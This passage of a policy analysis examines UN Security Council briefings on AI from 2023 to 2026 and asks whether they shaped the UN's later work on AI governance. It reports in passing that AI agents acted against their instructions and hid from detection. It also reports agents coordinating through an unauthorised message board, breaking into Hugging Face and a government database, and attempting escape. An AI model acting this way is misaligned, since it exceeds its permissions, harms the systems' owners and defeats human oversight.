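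Estonia had a similar experience with cybersecurity. After chairing the Council's first open debate on the subject in June 2021, it drafted a presidential statement and consulted the other members one by one. They generally supported its aims but disagreed about how international law applies to computer networks, and some feared getting ahead of talks in the General Assembly. Estonia dropped the draft.

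### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and convened a ministerial briefing during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Security Council Report considered it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting came soon after the summer's incidents, described in the section on LeCun. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

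The French foreign minister, Barrot, presided. The four briefers were Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, as The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) had announced. Bengio and Altman attended in person, and the other two joined remotely.

Bengio now co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI. He said AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had acted against their instructions and tried to avoid detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the three threats he named: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports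 that he also called for licensing the most advanced AI. Clark had not asked for licences in 2023.

Bengio rejected the claim, often made by AI companies, that competition prevents them from slowing down. He called the race "the product of choices" that the companies themselves had made. He is right that they could slow down together, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. This is a reason for the licensing he wanted, which would bind every developer in a country, though not developers elsewhere unless their governments adopted similar rules.

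Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them with human intentions, monitor them and keep them safe. This standard will be easier to meet if companies judge their own evidence. He also wanted common international standards for measuring AI's capabilities and risks, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to warn one another of new threats. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

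Amodei began with a benefit, a molecular machine that Anthropic had announced and that might lead to new gene therapies. He then warned of two dangers, biological weapons and AI that improves faster than its developers can control it. According to Xinhua, he proposed international cooperation in three areas:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
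- methods of evaluation and verification, so that states can assess the most advanced AI and check whether others keep their promises
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

Clark, also of Anthropic, had wanted governments to learn to test AI, but Amodei wanted them to agree on the tests and use them to check on each other. This is much harder, because a state would have to show outsiders enough of its most valuable systems to convince them. His proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would be easier for the Council to take up, and Morocco's comparison with resolution 1540 suggests how. When the Council renewed the committee that oversees that resolution in 2022, it had already expressed concern that terrorists might exploit rapid advances in science, and it could add a reference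 to AI. But resolution 1540 is about non-state groups, so a government's own weapons programme would need separate treatment.

Delangue's company had been the target of OpenAI's agents in July, so the Council heard from the heads of both companies. He wanted developers to share full agent traces, records of each step an agent took, so that others could learn from an attack. Attackers might also learn from a full trace how to repeat the attack, so companies would probably have to fix the weakness before publishing the trace. He considered the biggest risk to be the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended open-source AI as a remedy, as LeCun had in 2024.

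He also warned against frightening stories that treat AI as if it were human. Bengio had just told members that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". The two statements are compatible, since Bengio was describing how serious the actions were, not claiming that the agents had human motives. The conflict over policy is more serious, because a licensing system strict enough to contain the dangers Bengio described might also restrict the open models that Delangue wanted more people to use.

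All four agreed that companies and governments should report AI incidents in a more organised way. None of the briefers in 2023 or 2024 had proposed this, and it is modest enough for rivals to accept. Governments would find it difficult to decide whether a failed escape counts as an incident, who receives the report, and whether their armed forces must report too.

Three of the four briefers ran AI companies, whereas only one of the two specialists at each earlier session represented a company. None of the four came from China or a developing country. Strict testing could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors, while Hugging Face benefits when developers publish their models. The briefers' agreement on incident reporting is more persuasive because these companies' interests differ and because Bengio leads none of the companies he criticised.

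### How the permanent members answered

Barrot said that AI's abilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. The British foreign secretary, Miliband, argued that only regulation would let people enjoy the full benefits of AI, and wanted transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. This account comes from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua news agency report.

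Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, represented the United States. He said the speed of progress was no reason to pause, and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He did not reject dialogue itself, and the same article describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The American government was therefore willing to discuss the briefers' most widely shared concern with China, but did not want a UN body to supervise the result. In December 2024, Blinken had wanted the Council to help set and eventually enforce norms.

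China took the opposite position from the United States and called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Fu Cong asked countries to work together and give development and security equal weight. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments, which would leave little room for company executives.

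Neither Xinhua nor the Center on International Cooperation reports an agreed text from the meeting.

### Loss of control at the three sessions

In 2023 Clark described AI as unpredictable, and Zeng warned that superintelligence might have no reason to protect humanity. Both relied mainly on analogies and reasoning about future systems. In 2024 LeCun assured the Council that guardrails would keep advanced AI obedient, and Li did not discuss the problem. South Korea was the only member to discuss AI escaping human control at any length.

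By 2026 loss of control was the main subject. Bengio and Amodei both called it a major threat, and Altman made human control a condition for building advanced systems. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", which Clark had not said in 2023. The briefers could now also cite real break-ins. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That confirmation does not cover Amodei's larger claim about humanity.

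France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Loss of control was not its main argument. France's argument is safe because the Council already deals with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. An AI agent that escapes by accident is less familiar, since there may be no hostile government or armed group to sanction. The Council's treatment of Ebola suggests that it could still declare a threat to peace, but it would have to decide what it wanted the developer's government to do.

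### Two studies of the Council's capacity

For its March 2026 study of the Council's practice, Security Council Report listed the meetings, collected the texts, compared members' statements and examined how technology came up under five existing subjects: terrorism, sanctions, peacekeeping, the protection of civilians, and women, peace and security. It found that the Council has included technology in many of its resolutions on terrorism, that its approach under some other subjects is fragmented or contested, and that its general meetings on technology have rarely led to an agreed text. It recommends the informal expert group described in the section on Zeng, and that the Secretariat compile agreed Council language for diplomats to reuse. It also suggests that UN officials raise serious technological threats to missions under "any other business" in closed consultations, as already happens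 with other urgent problems.

The study's facts are easy to check, but its sponsors have a stake in the recommendations. Singapore supported the project and had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the Council could play a part in conflicts that AI intensifies. Security Council Report's regular donors include South Korea, Switzerland and the UAE, all of which had convened meetings on AI or science. The study does report the objections of Russia, China, Brazil and others at length.

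The NYU Center on International Cooperation's study, published that September, compares the Council's machinery with what AI is doing in three areas: military operations, civilian and hybrid attacks, and peacemaking. It identifies five gaps:

- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
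- The Council has not worked out when AI contributes to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding that opens the way to sanctions or force.
- The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

The third gap may be the hardest to close because the Council's founders designed it to deal with conduct that members could trace to particular states. When software recommends a target and an officer approves it within seconds, investigators may have to reconstruct what the program showed, what the officer understood and who set the rules. Private companies may hold much of that evidence. Better briefings would help with the first gap but would not make a company or an army hand over its records.

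Both studies advise the Council to adapt its existing mechanisms. The NYU study argues that the Council has most of the mechanisms it needs but lacks the political will to change how it uses them. It predicts the least resistance to using AI for conflict prevention and peace operations, the subject of the dialogue on 2 September. This is a realistic place to start, but the Council may become skilled at using AI in its own missions and still do nothing about AI in its members' weapons.

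### Why the permanent members' disagreement prevents a standing body

According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the permanent members are too divided to create a new subsidiary body or agenda item. A working group might avoid the veto, as the section on Zeng explained, but it would still need consensus. It would also need information that the most powerful members and their companies control. A body that the United States opposed would have trouble learning much about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

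The objections also differ, which makes compromise difficult. Russia objects to the Security Council as the venue and wants states to decide on controls nationally. The United States objects to global governance in any venue. China supports a large role for the UN but has preferred the General Assembly, where it has more allies. Moving the body to the Assembly might satisfy China but not the United States, and making its advice voluntary would not resolve Russia's objection to the venue. States developing military AI have another reason to resist any body that might examine it.

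A country's position can change with its government, as the American position did between December 2024 and September 2026. But Russia was already opposed when the United States wanted a larger role for the Council, and the United States had joined the opposition by the time France was calling for a global mechanism. A lasting body would have to survive several such changes.

### Would the Council have taken up AI anyway?

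Britain's session set a precedent for later presidencies by putting AI on the programme as a formal subject, inviting a company representative and a scientist, and getting the agenda adopted without a vote. The American session of 2024 followed this model closely. The December 2023 meeting on disinformation continued a discussion that had started at the British session.

However, most of the later conveners were interested in technology before they heard Clark and Zeng. Albania had organised a meeting with the United States on cyberattacks in May 2023. The UAE had co-sponsored China's meeting on emerging technologies in 2021, the United States had convened a briefing on technology and security in 2022, and France had helped organise a meeting on digital education in conflicts in 2020. Greece and South Korea were not Council members in July 2023, and Switzerland had joined only that January.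 The Council held five technology meetings in 2021 and three in 2023, so the British session did not start the rise in attention. Technology companies had also sent speakers before the British session, when Facebook, TikTok and Twitter were represented at a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech in October 2021.

If the briefings influenced any member, it was most likely Switzerland. It used Clark's and Zeng's remarks more than any other delegation did, and it then organised both science meetings of 2024. But its July 2023 statement already asked the Council to monitor technology proactively, and delegations usually write such statements in advance, so Switzerland may have held this view before the briefings. LeCun and Li could not have influenced the presidential statement that resulted from Switzerland's efforts, because it came two months before they spoke.

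Events outside the Council explain the September 2026 meeting better than any precedent. A French diplomatic source announced it only nine days beforehand, as concern about the most advanced systems was growing, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the General Assembly's debate that week, up from five speakers four years earlier. With so much interest among governments, and a presidency that changes every month, some member would very probably have called a formal meeting on AI by 2024 even if Britain had not. Britain's initiative probably made the first one happen sooner and helped establish its form.

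## What the rest of the UN did, and whether the briefings caused it

The specialists spoke after Guterres at both sessions. Most of what the UN has since done about AI outside the Security Council is closer to what he said than to what they said.

### What Guterres asked for

In July 2023 some states wanted a new UN entity to help govern AI, and Guterres welcomed their calls. He named three very different models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) wanted the new entity to gather expertise, support research and run agreed "mechanisms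 of monitoring and governance".

Guterres also explained why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available, private companies led the field, and AI tools could move around the world leaving little trace. The last point weakens the comparison with the IAEA, because its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, and copied files can't be measured that way. Inspectors could monitor large data centres instead, but he did not suggest this.

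He then previewed the New Agenda for Peace, which he published two days later. It asked states to write national strategies on AI, agree on rules for its military use and strengthen oversight of its use against terrorism. It also set a 2026 deadline for a binding treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight "and which cannot be used in compliance with" the law of armed conflict. A state could read the "and" as exempting any weapon it believes it can use lawfully, so the ban might be narrower than it sounds.

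In December 2024 Guterres repeated the call for a ban and the 2026 deadline. He recalled his support for a new entity but did not renew it, according to the UN Security Council record. Instead, he urged states to set up the scientific panel and global dialogue they had promised three months earlier. By then his advisers had declined to recommend an agency, which probably explains the change.

### The advisory body, the panel and the dialogue

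Those advisers were the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres launched on 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from government, business, universities and civil society but served in a personal capacity, according to *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance*, published by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Guterres asked them to work on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals. In remarks published by the United Nations (2023), he asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year, to feed into negotiations on a Global Digital Compact.

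In its final report, in September 2024, the body did not recommend an agency for now. According to Security Council Report, the body said states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks intensified. This leaves governments to argue about how much worse the risks must become before they need one. The body did recommend a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a network for training and expertise.

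World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future. They accepted the panel and the dialogue but only asked for options on funding. They chose something close to the IPCC and nothing like the IAEA, which were two of Guterres's three models.

The General Assembly took another eleven months to agree on the details. Resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus in August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and confined both to non-military uses. The panel's 40 experts finished their first report in three months and presented it in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In September the panel published a brief on AI agents that described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised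 message board before they broke into Hugging Face, the Center on International Cooperation reports. The panel can therefore respond to a new danger within weeks, which the IPCC, with its assessments every several years, was not designed to do.

The Assembly opened the dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, and more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by three legal scholars, compared the written statements and found that participants did not share a basic vocabulary. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the main group of developing countries, China's group on AI skills, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The scholars thought access to the technology was the subject most likely to produce commitments.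 They found very little in the statements about where states should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

### Resolutions on civilian and military AI

While the advisory body was at work, the United States and China each got a resolution through the Assembly. The American resolution, 78/265, passed on 21 March 2024 and promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China's, 78/311, passed on 1 July and was about helping poorer countries build AI skills. Both passed by consensus and left out military uses. Each sponsor then started a "group of friends", an informal club of supporting states. The United States led one with Morocco, and China led the other with Zambia.

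The Netherlands and South Korea led separate work on military AI. Their draft resolution affirmed that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to AI in the military domain. In committee in autumn 2024, 165 states voted for it, two voted against and six abstained. Russia, which voted against, objected that the text would fragment existing talks and that it set criteria for "responsible" use. The full Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, five days after LeCun and Li briefed the Council.

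The resolution asked Guterres to collect states' views, which he published in June 2025. That December the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal talks. They took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that experts described software that picks targets and software that advises commanders. One example was the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help find targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and cause wars to escalate by accident.

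Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They agreed on none, and Russia rejected all binding measures. South Korea's ambassador asked states to think about follow-up steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 the UN had a working scientific panel and a dialogue due to meet again in New York in May 2027, but no agency that could inspect AI developers or enforce rules. In September Guterres called for a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). This was a more modest proposal than the entity he had supported in 2023, since a framework does not need its own staff or inspectors.

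The United States opposed even that direction. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, telling the Council in September 2025 that his government would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. An agency that the United States did not join would have no authority over most of the leading developers.

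The treaty on autonomous weapons had also made too little progress for Guterres's deadline to be realistic. At consultations in 2025, he warned that "time is running out", according to the United Nations. A year later, governments still disagreed about whether any rules on military AI should be binding. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will inherit the unfinished proposals.

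### Four questions about influence

All of this happened after Clark and Zeng spoke, and some of it after LeCun and Li. That order of events is not enough to show influence. Four questions help to test it:

- Was the idea public before the briefing? If it was, the briefer did not originate it, though the briefing may still have helped it along.
- Does later wording match the briefer's? A match is good evidence only if the wording or the idea is unusual.
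- Does any document or participant credit the session? Diplomats sometimes give credit out of politeness and often omit it, so this evidence can mislead in both directions.
- Is there a better explanation? A cause that was already at work before the session, and that also accounts for its timing, is usually the better one.

### The advisory body as an example

The advisory body is a good example because it started only three months after the 2023 session and Zeng became a member.

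The idea of a UN advisory body on AI predated the July 2023 session by about three years. At that session, the Emirati minister reminded the Council that the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland had proposed a UN group on new technologies in 2018 (UN Security Council record). This became the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, whose work led to Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020. In the roadmap, Guterres promised an advisory body on AI with members from states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society, according to CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body*.

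Guterres returned to the plan in spring 2023. The United Nations' policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), dated 25 April, proposed what IISD summarised as a high-level body to review AI governance regularly. On 12 June, Guterres told reporters that he intended to create the body and would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA (China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023)). Security Council Report noted that he mentioned the body again at a Geneva summit on 6 July, twelve days before the Council met.

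The wording does not suggest that the specialists had influence either. Clark had wanted better tests, which were not among the body's three subjects, and Zeng had wanted a group that would advise the Council. The closest match is in the final report, which proposed an exchange on AI standards, including standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. Clark had complained that no such standards existed. But by September 2024 Britain and the United States had public institutes working on the problem, so the advisers did not need his speech to know about it.

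When Guterres launched the body, he credited a year of rapid advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators rather than the briefings (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). He had watched a video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. In December 2024 he reminded the Council of his own 2023 briefing but did not name Clark or Zeng.

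A better explanation is that Guterres had planned the advisory body for years and public alarm in 2023 gave him a reason to act. At his June press conference he said that scientists and experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously" (Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*). He almost certainly meant the previous month's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which Zeng had signed. Zeng may therefore have had a little influence on the advisory body as one of several hundred signatories, weeks before he briefed the Council.

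*A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a United Nations University paper, likewise treats the body as the latest step in a series that included UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a G7 commitment of May 2023. The Council session gave Guterres a prominent place to announce his plan, but he would very probably have carried it out anyway.

### The British summit

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. The signatories asked developers for suitable evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, and said governments should build up their own capability. This is close to what Clark had told the Council.

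But Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June, almost six weeks before Clark spoke. Clark cited it in his briefing to support his argument, as one of several policies and events that relied on testing. The similarity between the briefing and the summit is therefore poor evidence that Clark shaped the summit.

Direct contact between the company and the British government explains the similarity better. Sunak met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in May 2023, and in June he said that all three would give Britain early access to their models for safety research. Anthropic could therefore reach him without the Security Council. These contacts may also have led to Clark's invitation to New York, in which case the briefing and the summit had a common origin.

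### The other outcomes

The table applies the questions about earlier ideas, wording and better explanations to the remaining outcomes.

| Outcome | Earlier source of the idea | Closest match in a briefing | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | American framework for trustworthy AI, January 2023 | Clark on testing | Biden's AI policy |
| Resolution 78/311 | China's complaints about unequal access | Zeng on leaving no one behind | Competition for developing countries' support |
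| Global Digital Compact | Guterres's proposal of 2021 | LeCun on open models | Negotiations already under way |
| Scientific panel | Canadian and French proposal of 2018 | Zeng on scientific consensus | The advisory body's report |
| Military AI resolutions | Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Zeng on human control | Dutch and South Korean diplomacy |

The title of the American resolution contains the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which Clark did not use. The same words appear in the title of Biden's executive order of October 2023, so the phrase most likely came from the White House.

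LeCun's briefing could not have influenced the Compact, because leaders adopted it three months before he spoke. The Compact counts open AI models among the "digital public goods" that states should support, which is close to his request for a free model for everyone. Mozambique made a similar-sounding request in July 2023, for a "global digital pact" under which advanced countries would share their knowledge, but Rwanda and Sweden had been leading the Compact negotiations since January of that year.

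The scientific panel is the outcome closest to what a briefer wanted. Zeng had argued that experts could agree on technical matters more easily than diplomats, and the panel works on that principle. However, Guterres had named the IPCC as a model earlier in the same meeting, and Canada and France had announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018. The panel also reports to all UN members and cannot study military AI, which the group Zeng proposed would have had to do.

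The military resolutions had strong support from governments that were not on the Council in July 2023, including South Korea and the Netherlands, which led them. These two countries had begun their work in February 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI. LeCun and Li could not have influenced the 2024 text either, since the committee voted on it before they spoke.

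### ChatGPT, competition and rising attention

Three broader developments explain the timing of the UN's work better than the briefings do. The most important is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Guterres told the Council that generative AI had "shocked and impressed" him, although he had been speaking about AI for six years. ChatGPT's release also helps explain why Britain called the session. Much of what the UN did next was probably a response to ChatGPT rather than a result of the session, though their common cause can make the two look connected.

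Competition between the United States and China explains why the Assembly adopted two resolutions in a little over three months. Each government wanted to lead on a technology that mattered to most UN members, and each needed the support of developing countries. Both resolutions passed despite the rivalry because neither limited what the two powers could build. The rivalry also helps explain why the UN has made more progress on training and research than on restrictions.

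Attention to AI was also rising generally. Guterres recalled in September 2023 that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in the Assembly's annual debate in 2017, and said it was now "on everyone's lips" (The Washington Times (2023)). The previous section's count of five delegations dates from 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. The 128 that raised AI in 2026 outnumbered those that raised climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). These figures do not separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the Council sessions, since both fall in the same four years. But two meetings at which the specialists spoke for a few minutes each seem unlikely to account for much of such a large rise.

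### The best case for indirect influence

The 2023 session could have made the later negotiations on military AI a little easier, even if no resolution repeated the briefing's wording. Fifteen governments had to prepare a position on AI and security to take part, and some may never have needed one before. Diplomats who have written a national statement have arguments and contacts ready when a related draft reaches the General Assembly. The effect was probably small, because 165 states supported the draft in committee and most of them had never made a statement on AI in the Council.

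The sessions may also have made AI a more legitimate subject for foreign ministries. Until 2023, many could leave it to colleagues in technology or trade. A formal Council meeting chaired by a foreign minister was a sign that AI also concerned war and peace. Guterres also benefited from the meeting, since he could present his proposed entity and his weapons deadline to the Council two days before he published the New Agenda for Peace.

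The strongest evidence of indirect influence is that Zeng joined the advisory body three months after he spoke, and that body recommended the scientific panel. Anthropic and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the two briefers' institutions, were also on Britain's list of participants for the Bletchley Park summit. If the briefing helped Zeng get his seat, it gave him a chance to argue for scientific advice in a body that states were more likely to listen to.

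Yet Zeng had already worked with the UN as one of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so he was a natural candidate even without the Council briefing. He was one of the panel's 39 members, and nobody has shown that it was his idea. Li was already on Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board when she briefed the Council, so her UN role may have helped her get the invitation.

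A selection memo citing Zeng's briefing would show that it helped him get appointed, and a negotiator's notes might show that a delegation changed its position after hearing Clark. Without such documents, it remains plausible that the briefings indirectly influenced Zeng's appointment and a few delegations' positions, but other causes better explain the UN's main decisions on AI.
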